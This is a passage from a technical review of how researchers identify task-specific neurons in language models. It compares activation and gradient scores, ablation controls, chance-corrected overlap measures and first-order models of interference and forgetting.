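The weights also make the mathematics score more stable, because they are the same whatever text the researcher uses and only the input sizes can vary. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, provide some evidence that this matters. They scored units in Llama 3.1 8B on 8 passages and again on 128, then compared the 30 per cent that ranked lowest each time. The units were rows of weight matrices in both attention and feed-forward blocks, so not all of them were neurons. The Jaccard overlap, which would be about 0.18 by chance, was 0.98 for a row version of Wanda and 0.93 for mean absolute activation, but only 0.76 and 0.64 for two gradient methods.

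The 8 passages were among the 128, which raises all four figures somewhat. Mean activation, which does not multiply by weight sizes, was almost as stable as Wanda, so much of the stability probably comes from averaging. Li and Subramani did not try an activation score, but the lower figures for gradient methods suggest that they might have found more shared neurons if they had.

Another possible reason for the variation between examples is that a benchmark task combines many smaller jobs. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) applied gradient attribution to ten million prompts in Llama 3.1 8B to find groups of neurons that are repeatedly important together, without defining any tasks in advance. One group promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an". Of the 20,339 prompts on which this group passed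 their ablation tests, 99.7 per cent ended in "an". Neurons can evidently recur reliably for a job this narrow, but two science questions may involve quite different jobs.

#### Changing the text or the method

Drawing a new random sample from the same dataset is a fairly easy test of repeatability, because a different kind of text may change the ranking. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), a pruned Qwen3 model retained 61 per cent of its original performance when the calibration set was 1,408 texts of eleven kinds, and 70 per cent when it was 640 texts of five kinds, all involving text generation. With a second version of the pruning method, the same change raised the figure from 44 to 51 per cent. The smaller set worked better because it recovered much of the model's ability to generate text, so a larger calibration set is not always better.

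The choice of scoring method can have an even greater effect. Li and Subramani's two gradient methods produced neuron sets for the same task with a Jaccard overlap of only 0.16, which means the sets share about 28 per cent of their neurons if they are equal in size. This is many times more than chance, since each set contains at most about 1 per cent of the model's neurons, but nearly three quarters of each set still depends on the method used.

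Both methods start from the same formula, which multiplies the activation difference by the gradient. One averages the gradient over several points between the altered input and the original. The other, relevance patching (RelP), replaces the gradient with a signal that keeps the total score constant as it passes back from layer to layer. If two such closely related methods disagree this much, a low overlap between two tasks' sets is hard to interpret when the sets come from different methods.

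### High activity is not importance

A score can select the same neurons every time and still select the wrong ones. Activation scores measure how active a neuron is, but its importance also depends on how sensitive the output is to it. If m is the model's score for the right answer and a is a neuron's activation, then

change in m if the neuron is set to zero ≈ −a · ∂m/∂a.

An activation score uses only the first factor, a. Suppose the gradient ∂m/∂a is 0.01 for neuron P in the earlier example and 0.4 for neuron Q. P is more active (5.0 versus 2.0), but setting it to zero would lower m by only about 0.05, compared with about 0.8 for Q.

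A very active neuron can have a small gradient because its output vector is short, because later layers do not use the direction in which it moves the running state, or because later neurons cancel its effect. Multiplying the activation by the length of the output vector corrects only for a short output vector.

Han and colleagues also replace the activation with the difference between its values on an original and an altered input. To score highly in a test of grammatical number, for instance, a neuron must respond differently to singular and plural, and that difference must affect the prediction. A neuron that is equally active on both inputs scores zero, even if it is highly active.

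Gradients can be misleading because they describe the effect of a very small change, while setting a neuron to zero may be a large one. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient at several points between the neuron's original value and zero. Arora and colleagues compared a ten-point version, which needs ten backward passes, with RelP, which needs only one. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, RelP selected better neurons in almost every setting. Neurons counted as better if a small set of them reproduced the model's behaviour when everything else was held at its average, and if removing that set largely destroyed the behaviour.

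#### When activation is enough

*UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether activation is a good enough score can depend on the architecture. The method aims to make an image classifier forget one class, such as cats, using only forward passes on images of that class. It repeatedly finds the highest-scoring units in the late layers and weakens the weights into and out of them. The paper judges the result by how far the model's accuracy on the forgotten and remaining classes differs from that of a model retrained without the forgotten class.

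Mean activation worked well in ResNet-18, a convolutional network. With all the images of a class available, the edited network ended up 0.08 points from the retrained one on a ten-class test. In a vision transformer, the closest equivalent score left the model 95.4 points away, hardly better than the 98.1 points of the unedited model. Muizz and colleagues then scored each neuron by its contribution to the class:

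score = average of a · (v · u) / σ,

where a is the activation, v is the output vector, u is the direction in the running state that raises the model's score for the class, and σ is the scale of the final normalisation. This reduced the distance to 11.5 points.

The difference arises because the ResNet's classifier reads the average activation of each late unit directly, and these activations are never negative. A transformer neuron affects the classifier only through its output vector, so a large activation may push the output towards the class, away from it, or in an irrelevant direction. Language models have the same structure, so the result is relevant to them, though Muizz and colleagues tested only one network of each type. They chose the settings for each score separately, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the failure.

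*UnAct* uses a contribution score that needs no backward pass but is otherwise close to a gradient score, since it omits only a neuron's effects through later layers. The paper therefore doesn't test the simpler contribution score from the previous section, which uses the length of v but ignores its direction.

### Testing scores by ablation

Removing any large set of neurons may damage a model, so an ablation result needs a comparison with a random set of the same size. Li and Subramani drew this random set from the neurons outside the task's own set and calculated

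necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the task's set) / original accuracy.

A necessity of zero means the chosen neurons matter no more than random ones. Necessity was about 51 points for sets of neurons shared by at least half the examples. It fell to 5–19 points for sets shared by at least 85 per cent, so most of the effect depended on neurons shared by at least half the examples but fewer than 85 per cent.

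Ablating the common neurons clearly harmed addition, colour copying and both sets of science questions. It did little harm to Boolean logic, although that task's examples shared relatively many neurons, and it did not change accuracy at finding indirect objects. So repeatability was a poor guide to importance, even with gradient attribution. Li and Subramani also tested each task after ablating the other tasks' neurons, and for most tasks this did much less harm than ablating the task's own.

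Even a random set of equal size may be too weak a comparison if the intervention changes the chosen neurons more than the random ones. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, ablation replaces a neuron's activation with that neuron's average in the other languages, so the neurons selected by the paper's score change a lot by design. The study therefore compared them with the same number of random neurons from each layer, shifted by the same number of standard deviations.

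In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the selected neurons raised the loss on the target language by 1.198 on average. Changing the random neurons raised it by 0.013, and raised the loss on other languages just as much. The results were similar for SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters. This is strong evidence that a score computed from forward passes alone can find neurons that matter, at least for something as distinctive as language.

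#### Comparing two activation-based scores

The same study compared its score with LAPE in Llama 3.1 8B. Its score selected 2,972 neurons, and LAPE selected 4,587. Per neuron, ablating the study's selections did about five times as much damage to the target language as ablating LAPE's. When both methods selected the same number of neurons, damage from the study's selections was still four to eight times more concentrated on the target language. The difference was largest for English, where ablating LAPE's neurons had no measurable effect on the language.

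Ablating the 989 neurons that both methods chose raised the loss on the target language by 0.265. Ablating the 3,598 that only LAPE chose raised it by just 0.103, although there were more than three times as many. So most of the neurons LAPE chose fire selectively but apparently do little for the language they respond to.

Ablating the distribution-aware neurons also lowered accuracy in the target language more than ablating LAPE's did. The drop was 4.9 percentage points versus 2.8 on a reading test, and 9.4 versus 7.0 on school mathematics. Neither method had much effect on other languages.

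LAPE is also sensitive to which value in a gated layer is used as the activation. The gate is positive on about a quarter of tokens, and that share varies by language. The product of the gate and the second weighted sum is positive about half the time in every language, so counting its positive values barely distinguishes languages. When the study scored the product instead of the gate in Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio of damage in the target language to damage in other languages fell from 22.8 to 4.5 for LAPE and from 273.7 to 193.9 for the distribution-aware score.

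#### Activation against gradient scores

Eswar and colleagues compared activation and gradient scores by removing the 30 per cent of units that each ranked lowest and, separately, the 30 per cent that each ranked highest. They then measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. If a score is good, removing the lowest-ranked units should raise perplexity only a little, and removing the highest-ranked units should raise it a lot. The table also repeats the Jaccard overlaps between the rankings from 8 passages and those from 128.

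| Score in Llama 3.1 8B | Jaccard overlap, 8 and 128 passages | Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Perplexity without the highest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, by row | 0.98 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean absolute activation | 0.93 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.76 | 98 | 1.4 million |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.64 | 830 | 8.3 million |

The two most repeatable scores gave by far the worst results. Removing the units they ranked lowest made the model worse than a uniform guess over its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. So although measuring agreement between samples takes little compute, it can't replace an ablation test.

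However, the size of the gap is a misleading measure of how well the scores choose neurons. Eswar and colleagues ranked the units of all layers together, which puts activation scores at a disadvantage because activations tend to grow with depth. In a control experiment, they removed as many units from each layer as the gradient methods did, but chose them at random. Perplexity was 1,301 with the layer shares from integrated gradients and 459 with those from relevance propagation. Both are far better than mean activation's result, and the second is better than the result with relevance propagation's own choice of units. Much of the gradient methods' advantage must therefore come from how many units they remove from each layer.

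The last column is also little help in judging the top of the rankings, where the task neuron sets come from. Removing 30 per cent of the most important units destroys the model whichever score is used, and at that point the difference between a perplexity of 1 million and one of 8 million is hardly informative.

Koltcov and colleagues avoided the problem of layers by removing the same share of neurons from each layer. In a small mathematics model, they compared Wanda with random selection and with a Taylor score, a form of gradient attribution. Before pruning, the model solved 88 per cent of 50 second-order differential equations.

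| Lowest-ranked neurons removed from each layer | Wanda | Taylor | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58% | 82% | 48% |
| 10% | 58% | 68% | 22% |
| 20% | 44% | 48% | 0% |

The gradient score did clearly better at 5 per cent, but by 20 per cent the difference was only two problems. Wanda was only slightly better than random selection at 5 per cent but far better at higher levels. On easier equations, pruning with either score kept accuracy at 90 per cent or above at every level, while random pruning reduced it to 18 per cent at the highest level.

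In the same model, calibration made more difference than the gradient. After the AI agent pruned 20 per cent, using whole answers for calibration, the model solved 70 per cent of these equations, against 48 per cent with the Taylor score. However, the researchers did not try the Taylor score with the agent's calibration.

These pruning experiments test whether the lowest-ranked neurons are dispensable. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, tested the highest-ranked ones by intervening on 100 neurons per task, or 0.03 per cent of the feed-forward neurons in a 7-billion-parameter model. The tasks were recognising names, identifying phrases, judging sentiment and commonsense reasoning. They used three models and identified the neurons from only five examples per task.

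Intervening on the 100 most active neurons never lowered accuracy by more than 2 per cent of its original value, about the same as for random neurons. In Llama 2 7B, intervening on neurons chosen by three existing gradient methods lowered it by 13 to 35 per cent on average. This agrees with the much older result for BERT. In Llama 2 13B, the drop was only 4 to 5 per cent, so a high gradient score doesn't guarantee that a neuron matters to the task either.

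Together, these comparisons favour gradient scores for picking out a few important neurons. They are less conclusive about task neuron sets that contain at least 1 per cent of the model's neurons. A set of that size could include many important neurons even if the 100 most active ones do nothing for the task.

### Neurons that work against the task

Li and colleagues also looked for neurons that make the right answer less likely. Their method, NeuronLLM, turns each task into multiple-choice questions and applies integrated gradients to the probability of the right option relative to the other three. A neuron's score is positive if it supports the right answer and negative if it works against it. To reduce the influence of lucky guesses, they presented each question three times, with the options in a different order each time, and added up the scores. They also discarded neurons whose scores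 were among the most positive on one question and among the most negative on another.

Silencing the opposing neurons raised accuracy by 10.8 per cent of its original value in Llama 2 7B, 19.3 per cent in Baichuan 2 7B and 3.7 per cent in Llama 2 13B. Doubling their activations lowered it by 44.6, 28.9 and 26.0 per cent respectively. With the total held at 100 neurons, manipulating supporting and opposing neurons together had a greater effect than manipulating either kind alone. The figures for the combination somewhat overstate the effect, because Li and colleagues tried a range of mixtures and reported the best.

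Mean absolute activation cannot distinguish neurons that support the right answer from neurons that oppose it, because both can be equally active. Ablating a set that contains both kinds could leave accuracy almost unchanged even if every neuron in it matters. A weak ablation result therefore does not necessarily mean that the selected neurons are irrelevant.

Li and colleagues found neurons that support one task and oppose another, which also complicates the use of overlap. If a shared neuron supports task A but works against task B, removing it harms A and may improve B. The overlap between the two tasks' sets would correctly indicate that the tasks affect each other, but it would wrongly suggest that removing the neuron harms B.

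#### Neurons that can replace one another

Ablation can also miss important neurons when other neurons do the same work. Shilov and colleagues found that removing any one neuron from the group that handles words after "an" did almost no damage, but removing several could seriously disrupt the prediction. Ablating these neurons one at a time would therefore make all of them look unimportant.

They therefore tested the group as a whole on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". They measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero if the predictions stay the same. Removing six neurons from the group, one in each of six layers, gave a median of 4.99, while removing six random neurons had almost no effect. They then removed all 86,016 neurons in those layers except the six and four others that are important for a large share of all prompts. The median change was 0.053.

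This is much stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy alone, because it shows that the six neurons are necessary and, within their layers, nearly sufficient. But such cases are the exception, since the groups that Shilov and colleagues found could account for the contribution of at least one layer in only 10.3 per cent of ten million new prompts.

Different sets can also work equally well. Two prunings by Koltcov and colleagues' agent had almost no neurons in common. The pruned models solved 84 and 86 per cent of the second-order equations the agent had used to tune its choices, compared with 88 per cent for the original model. Similarly, when Eswar and colleagues removed units to make models refuse harmful requests, two gradient methods both succeeded, although they chose largely different units.

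The Jaccard overlap of 0.16 between the neuron sets found by Li and Subramani's two methods may therefore not mean that either method is wrong. When several sets of neurons can do the same job, each method may find a different one. Similarly, the sets for two tasks that rely on shared neurons might overlap very little because each set contains only some of the neurons involved.

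## From overlap to expected damage: the measures and the theory

Overlap can also suggest a connection where there is none, because two unrelated sets will share some neurons by chance. An overlap figure therefore means little without knowing how the researcher calculated it and how much random sets of the same size would overlap. Even then, it is only a count of shared neurons, whereas the damage depends on how much changing those neurons affects the other task's loss.

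### Two measures of overlap

The Jaccard overlap divides the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The other common measure divides by the size of one set:

s = |A ∩ B| / |A|.

If two sets contain the same number of neurons, their Jaccard overlap J and their overlap as a share of set size s are related by J = s/(2 − s), or s = 2J/(1 + J). For example, two sets of 100 neurons that share 50 have s = 50 per cent and J = 33 per cent. Papers often report "overlap" without specifying the measure.

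If the sets differ in size, the share of neurons they have in common depends on which set it is measured against. A small set can lie entirely inside a large one and still cover only a small part of it.

Researchers also differ in how they combine layers. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) take the 10 per cent of neurons with the highest mean absolute activation in each layer, calculate the Jaccard overlap for each layer, and average the results. Pooling the selected neurons from all layers before calculating the overlap can give a different number. Suppose a model has two layers of equal size, and two tasks share all their selected neurons in one layer and none in the other. The average of the layer overlaps is 0.5, but the pooled overlap is 0.33, because the layer with no shared neurons adds twice as many neurons to the union.

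### What chance would produce

Suppose a model has N neurons and two random sets each hold a fraction p of them. Any given neuron is in both sets with probability p², so the sets should share about p²N neurons. The number in at least one set is about 2pN − p²N. Dividing one by the other gives the chance overlap:

J ≈ p²N / (2pN − p²N) = p/(2 − p).

As a share of set size, chance overlap is simply p. The table applies this to the 352,000 neurons of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

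| Share of neurons kept | Neurons per set | Shared by chance | Chance overlap, share of set | Chance overlap, Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 352 | 0.35 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 3,520 | 35 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 35,200 | 3,520 | 10% | 5.3% |
| 40% | 140,800 | 56,320 | 40% | 25% |

A Jaccard overlap of 10 per cent would be about 200 times the chance level at a 0.1 per cent cutoff, about twice the chance level at a 10 per cent cutoff, and well below the chance level at a 40 per cent cutoff. Overlaps from two papers with different cutoffs are therefore not comparable unless they are corrected for chance.

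With this many neurons, chance overlap also varies very little. The standard deviation of the number of shared neurons is about p(1 − p)√N, which is 6 neurons at the 1 per cent cutoff and 53 at 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, a Jaccard overlap of 5.6 per cent would be four standard deviations above chance. Almost any real overlap will therefore be statistically significant, even if it is too small to matter in practice.

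### The case of SelectInfer

*SelectInfer* reports an overlap of 24 to 26 per cent between different tasks and presents this as proof that each task activates its own neurons. The paper gives no formula for overlap, and the two possible readings have different chance levels, so what the figure shows depends on which measure was used.

If these figures are Jaccard overlaps, they are at chance for sets that hold 40 per cent of each layer. If they are shares of set size, chance is 40 per cent, and the tasks share far fewer neurons than random sets would. That would be odd for a score based on raw activity, which doesn't favour neurons that are active on only one task.

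The paper's other figure for overlap between different tasks, 68 to 72 per cent, is far above chance on either reading. In the same analysis, about 60 per cent of the neurons were common to all three tasks (question answering, summarisation and translation). The lower figure may have been calculated after removing these common neurons. If two sets share 70 per cent of their neurons, removing the 60 per cent common to all three tasks leaves 10 per cent shared out of the remaining 40, an overlap of 25 per cent. The paper doesn't describe such a step, so this is only a guess, but it would reconcile the two figures.

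If that is what happened, the lower figure would predict interference poorly, because it would leave out the neurons whose removal could affect every task.

Repeatability gives a second point of comparison, because two samples of the same task should overlap at least as much as two different tasks. Yet *SelectInfer*'s sets for the same task overlapped slightly less than its sets for different tasks did in the 68 to 72 per cent analysis, probably because of sample size. Each same-task set came from ten prompts, while each set in the different-task comparison came from 100 and was therefore less noisy. A fair comparison would use the same number of prompts for both.

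### Overlap changes with depth

One figure for the whole model can also hide large differences between layers. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. They recorded activations at the last token of each prompt and kept the 500 neurons with the highest mean activation in each layer, which is 4.5 per cent of the layer's 11,008 neurons. Two random sets of this size would share about 23 neurons on average, a Jaccard overlap of 2.3 per cent.

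At layer 5, nearly all pairs of subjects had relatively high overlap. At layers 15 and 25, related subjects overlapped much more than unrelated ones, most clearly at layer 25. At layer 35, near the end of the model, overlap rose again and the groups of related subjects became less distinct.

Some of the overlap between subjects at layer 5 may come from the format of the test. Early layers respond largely to the current token, and the last token of a multiple-choice prompt is probably the same for law as for chemistry. A researcher who looked only at layer 5 might therefore overestimate the risk that a change aimed at one subject would damage all the others.

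#### Matching chance to the layer

The formula p/(2 − p) assumes that the sets are spread evenly over the model. If both tasks favour the same layers, even random choices within those layers will overlap more. Suppose two sets each hold 10 per cent of a model's neurons, all in the same quarter of the layers. Each set then holds 40 per cent of the neurons in those layers, so the chance overlap is 25 per cent instead of 5.3 per cent.

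In general, if layer l has nₗ neurons and the two sets hold fractions pₗ and qₗ of it, then

expected number of shared neurons = Σ nₗ pₗ qₗ.

The correction can be large in real models. Tang and colleagues found that about 30 per cent of the language neurons in Llama 2 70B are in its second layer, which has about 28,700 neurons in total. If two languages each have 5,500 neurons, spread across the layers in those same proportions, random sets of that size drawn from the whole model would share about 13 neurons, while random sets matched to the number in each layer would share nearly 100 in the second layer alone.

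So an overlap seven times the simple chance level could mean only that the model uses the second layer heavily for both languages. This may still matter to someone planning an edit, because changing that layer could harm both languages. But the overlap would not show that the languages depend on the same neurons within the layer.

### What ablation does to another task

To get from overlap to damage, imagine a dial cᵢ on each neuron that multiplies its activation. The dial normally stands at 1, and ablating the neuron turns it to 0. If S is the set of neurons that a researcher ablates, the change in task B's loss is

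damage to B = Σ dᵢ + ½ Σ Σ hᵢⱼ + remainder,

where i and j run over the neurons in S. The first-order term for neuron i is

dᵢ = −(aᵢ · ∂L/∂aᵢ), summed over tokens and averaged over B's examples.

Here L is the loss on task B, and aᵢ is neuron i's activation on B's text, not on A's. The second derivative hᵢⱼ measures the interaction between neurons i and j, that is, how much changing one neuron's activation changes the effect of changing the other's. The term hᵢᵢ measures how neuron i's own effect changes as its activation falls.

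In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) used the first-order term to decide which parts of an image classifier to remove. They treated the parts as independent and ignored higher-order terms, mainly because those took a lot of computation. They used the term's absolute value because they wanted to remove parts whose removal changed the loss as little as possible in either direction. This gave better accuracy than the signed value.

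Predicting damage requires the sign of dᵢ, which an activation score does not give. If dᵢ is negative, ablating the neuron should improve performance on B. When Pan and colleagues amplified the neurons most active for each subject, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points in chemistry but fell by 5.0 in philosophy.

#### First-order effects that cancel

The first-order terms are also limited because, at a minimum of the training loss, they must average to zero over the training text for every neuron. Scaling a neuron's activation has the same effect as scaling its output vector, which is a trained parameter. At such a minimum, a small change to any parameter has no first-order effect on the average loss. So if scaling up a neuron's activation slightly would lower the loss on some of the training text, it must raise the average loss on the rest.

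Real models are only roughly at such a minimum, but the argument explains why older pruning methods leave out the first-order term and rely on second derivatives. According to *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), these methods assume that the gradient is negligible, the change is small, and the curvature stays constant over that change.

Neither approach is obviously right for task neurons. Training did not minimise the loss on a single task, so the gradient of that loss need not be zero. Molchanov and colleagues point out that even over all the training text, where the first-order terms average to about zero, individual examples still have large ones. But ablating a neuron is not a small change, so the second-order terms may be too large to ignore.

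#### Interactions

A count of shared neurons represents interaction terms least well. When two neurons can replace each other, like those Shilov and colleagues found for words after "an", both first-order terms are close to zero, and nearly all the damage from ablating the pair comes from their interaction.

A set of 1 per cent of Llama 2 7B's neurons contains about 6 million pairs that could interact. Pan and colleagues' experiment suggests that interactions can be large. Amplifying neurons in one layer at a time improved accuracy on validation questions for 21 layers, by up to 1.17 percentage points. Amplifying neurons in all 21 layers at once improved accuracy on the test questions by only 1.36 points, and doing so in all 36 layers lowered it by 2.15. Selection probably explains some of the shortfall, because a layer can appear helpful on the validation questions by chance. Selection is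 unlikely to explain the 2.15-point loss, but that loss also reflects layers that lowered accuracy on their own.

### How accurate is the first-order estimate?

Researchers have compared first-order estimates with real interventions, mostly ones that replace an activation with its value on a different input. The first-order estimate of this replacement's effect is called attribution patching, and its accuracy varies greatly.

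In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimated effects of connections between parts of a language model explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the true effects, and were about twice as large on average. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and true effects in models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5. A researcher could not have detected the failure in π0.5 from the estimates alone.

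Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for the source of the error. For a change δ in an activation, the true effect is

effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives and the remainder grows with the cube of the size of δ. They found that most of the error came from the middle term. It was also hard to guess from the neuron alone. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). A correction based on the neuron's own curvature produced errors of more than 750 per cent, which was worse than no correction.

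The curvature comes from later layers, so the same neuron can have a predictable effect on one task and an unpredictable effect on another, depending on what those layers do with its output.

Zhang and Wang also propose a warning sign, the ratio of the second-order term to the first-order estimate:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 · |gradient · δ|).

A score far below 1 means the estimate is probably sound, while a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Calculating the second-order term takes one extra backward pass. For large changes, splitting δ into K equal steps and correcting each one separately reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K². Using five steps cut the error by up to 82 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B.

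These corrections apply to one component at a time. Zhang and Wang note that the number of calculations needed to measure every interaction separately grows with the square of the number of components. But forecasting the damage from ablating a particular set requires only the total for that set, which a single extra backward pass for all its components together would give. This takes more work than counting shared neurons, but far less than testing every pair.

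### When the change is to the weights

Editing and fine-tuning change a model's weights, and here activation scores have a better justification. Suppose an edit aimed at task A adds Δvᵢ to the output vector of neuron i. On a token of task B, this changes the output of the neuron's block by

Σ aᵢ Δvᵢ,

where the sum runs over the edited neurons and aᵢ is again the activation on B's text. If all the edited neurons have an activation of exactly zero on B, the edit cannot affect B at all. Ablating such neurons has no effect on B either. Changes to a neuron's input weights are less safe, because they can make it active on text where it was silent before.

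So low activity can show that an edit won't harm a task, but high activity doesn't mean that it will. The guarantee holds only when activations are at or very near zero, and a neuron can fall outside task B's set without meeting that condition. At a 1 per cent cutoff, 99 per cent of neurons are outside the set, and many of them may be moderately active on B. If an edit touches 3,500 such neurons and each adds 0.0001 to B's loss, the total increase is 0.35.

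#### Drift and curvature

Training moves many weights at once, so one needs an expression for the total effect. Let δ be the whole change in the weights. Ding and colleagues write the change in B's loss as

damage to B = gᵀδ + ½ δᵀH̄δ,

where g is the gradient of B's loss before the change and H̄ is an average of its second derivatives along the path from the old weights to the new ones. The formula is exact if the loss is smooth, because the average takes care of any change in curvature on the way.

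The first term is the change in B's loss from moving along its existing slope, which may be small if the loss was already near a minimum. The second term depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. A small change in a direction where B's loss curves steeply can do more harm than a large change in a flat direction.

The formula also makes clear what overlap leaves out. Split the change into a part v, which falls on neurons that both tasks use, and a part r, which falls everywhere else. Then

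damage to B = gᵀδ + ½ vᵀH̄v + vᵀH̄r + ½ rᵀH̄r.

A forecast from shared neurons uses only v, so it works if the terms that contain r are small, including the interaction between v and r. Ding and colleagues use this decomposition for a different split, between the part of an update they undo and the part they keep. They stress that a small or sparse update does not by itself make the other terms negligible.

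In a model trained on several subjects in turn, researchers measured the curvature of the mathematics loss along the part of a later update that they had identified as likely to cause conflict. The curvature was 7.4 times that along a random direction involving the same total number of units, but only 4.5 times that along a random direction with the same number of units in each layer. As with overlap, a control that ignores layers overstates how much the chosen units differ from random ones.

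The curvature also varied widely during the later training. Along the same direction, it was 0.0032 before that training began, 0.0172 at step 150, and negative at two later checkpoints (−0.0087 and −0.0043). Measuring with a smaller step halved the first value, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. The change of sign is still a problem for any forecast that relies on curvature measured before training.

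### When first-order models of forgetting hold

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested directly whether measurements made at the start of fine-tuning could predict what a model would forget. They nudged the weights in eight directions chosen from gradients, rather than using neuron sets, and measured how each nudge changed the model's preference for the right answer to each of 64 facts. A fact counted as forgotten if a wrong answer became more likely than the right one.

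The method predicted the effects of small changes very accurately. In six models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the correlations between predicted and measured effects were 0.974 to 0.998. But five preregistered predictions about forgetting failed on new data. One was that a change to the training noise would shift the rate of forgetting by 14.5 percentage points, but the measured shift was 3.2 points.

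The reason is that training moved the weights outside the region in which the method was known to work. In the smallest model, Su and Zhang had checked the method for weight changes of up to 0.08, but forgetting a typical fact required a change of about 1.4, or 18 times as much. Random variation between training batches alone moved the weights by about 0.77 in 40 steps, so every run left that region. They also prove that measurements inside such a region, however precise, cannot determine what happens outside it.

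Doubling a nudge roughly doubled its effect throughout the run with plain stochastic gradient descent, but only for about the first ten steps with Adam, a more common algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight.

First-order measurements could still identify facts that were safe. Su and Zhang compared how far each fact was from being forgotten with how much its sensitivity to nudges could change the prediction during the run. The first quantity was larger for 1,436 facts, about 31 per cent of those they could assess, and none of these facts was forgotten in nearly 45,000 combinations of a fact and a training run. When the second was at least 16 times the first, 63 per cent of facts were forgotten in at least one run.

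Most of the facts that failed this test also survived, so failing it was only weak evidence that a fact would be forgotten. The measurements took about as much compute as 38 short training runs, while an activation score takes only a few forward passes. If such detailed measurements can establish safety for only a third of facts, a simple count of shared neurons is unlikely to predict forgetting with much precision.

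### What overlap has to assume

Overlap can replace these sums only under fairly strict conditions. Consider ablating task A's neuron set and predicting the damage to B from the number of shared neurons. The count is proportional to the damage if:

- B depends very little on the neurons outside its own set
- every shared neuron matters about equally to B
- ablating any of them harms B, so that no effects cancel
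- interactions are negligible, or grow in step with the number of shared neurons.

The damage is then the number of shared neurons times the average damage per neuron. If that average is about the same for every task and all sets have the same size, ranking tasks by Jaccard overlap also ranks them by damage, because more shared neurons means a higher overlap. For this to hold for weight edits, the edit must change each shared neuron by a similar amount and in a direction that is about equally harmful.

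No real model will meet these conditions exactly, but if the departures are unrelated to overlap, they only add noise, and overlap could still predict damage on average over many pairs of tasks. The errors matter more when predicting damage for a single pair.

### Four tasks

A small example shows how wrong the forecast can be. A researcher deletes the three neurons in task A's set, {1, 2, 3}. Tasks B, C and D also have three-neuron sets, and the effects of the deletions add up without interacting.

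| Task | Neuron set | Jaccard overlap with A | Loss from deleting 1 | Loss from deleting 2 | Loss from deleting 3 | Total change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | {3, 4, 5} | 0.2 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.30 | +0.33 |
| C | {3, 4, 6} | 0.2 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| D | {4, 5, 6} | 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.30 |

B and C overlap equally with A, and both share neuron 3 with it. Performance on B drops sharply, while performance on C improves slightly because neuron 3 hurts performance on C. Neuron 3 might have an activation of 3.0 and a gradient of −0.1 on B's text, and an activation of 5.0 and a gradient of +0.01 on C's text. An activation score would then rank neuron 3 higher for C than for B.

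D is damaged almost as much as B, even though it shares no neurons with A and would look like the safest of the three tasks judged by overlap alone. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 all matter to D, but not enough to be among its top three. If D's set held six neurons instead of three, it could include all of them, so the zero in the table is a result of the cutoff.

Comparing the overlaps with chance does not distinguish B from C. In a model with 1,000 neurons, two random sets of three would have an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.0015, so an overlap of 0.2 is more than 100 times the chance level for both.

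A better forecast from forward passes would ignore B's neuron set and sum the activations of A's neurons on B's text, perhaps multiplying each by the length of the neuron's output vector. This would reveal the risk to D, whose total would no longer be zero, but it would still fail for C. If neurons 1 and 2 have activations of 0.5 on both B and C, and all three have activations of 1.0 on D, the totals are 4.0 for B, 6.0 for C and 3.0 for D. C gets the highest total even though it benefits from the deletion. Only a score that includes the gradient ranks the tasks correctly here, and it does so because the example leaves out interactions.

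#### Damage in one direction

The same example shows how damage can be one-sided even though overlap is symmetric. Deleting A's set changes B's loss by a sum over neurons 1, 2 and 3, computed from B's activations and gradients. Deleting B's set changes A's loss by a sum over neurons 3, 4 and 5, computed from A's. Only neuron 3 appears in both sums, and it can matter much more to one task than to the other.

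If deleting neuron 3 raises A's loss by 0.01 and deleting neurons 4 and 5 does not change it, then removing A's neurons raises B's loss by 0.33, while removing B's neurons raises A's by only 0.01. The overlap is 0.2 in both directions. Measuring overlap as a share of each set's size would not help, because that share depends on direction only when the sets differ in size, and the larger set is not necessarily more vulnerable.

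The damage from weight changes can be just as one-sided, because it depends on one task's update and the curvature of the other task's loss. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, training on general questions after mathematics harmed performance in mathematics, but training in the opposite order left question answering largely intact.

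## Ablating one task's neurons and testing the others

We have to find out by experiment how often overlap mispredicts interference in real models. Much of the evidence comes from the 46-task ablation study by Han and colleagues.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

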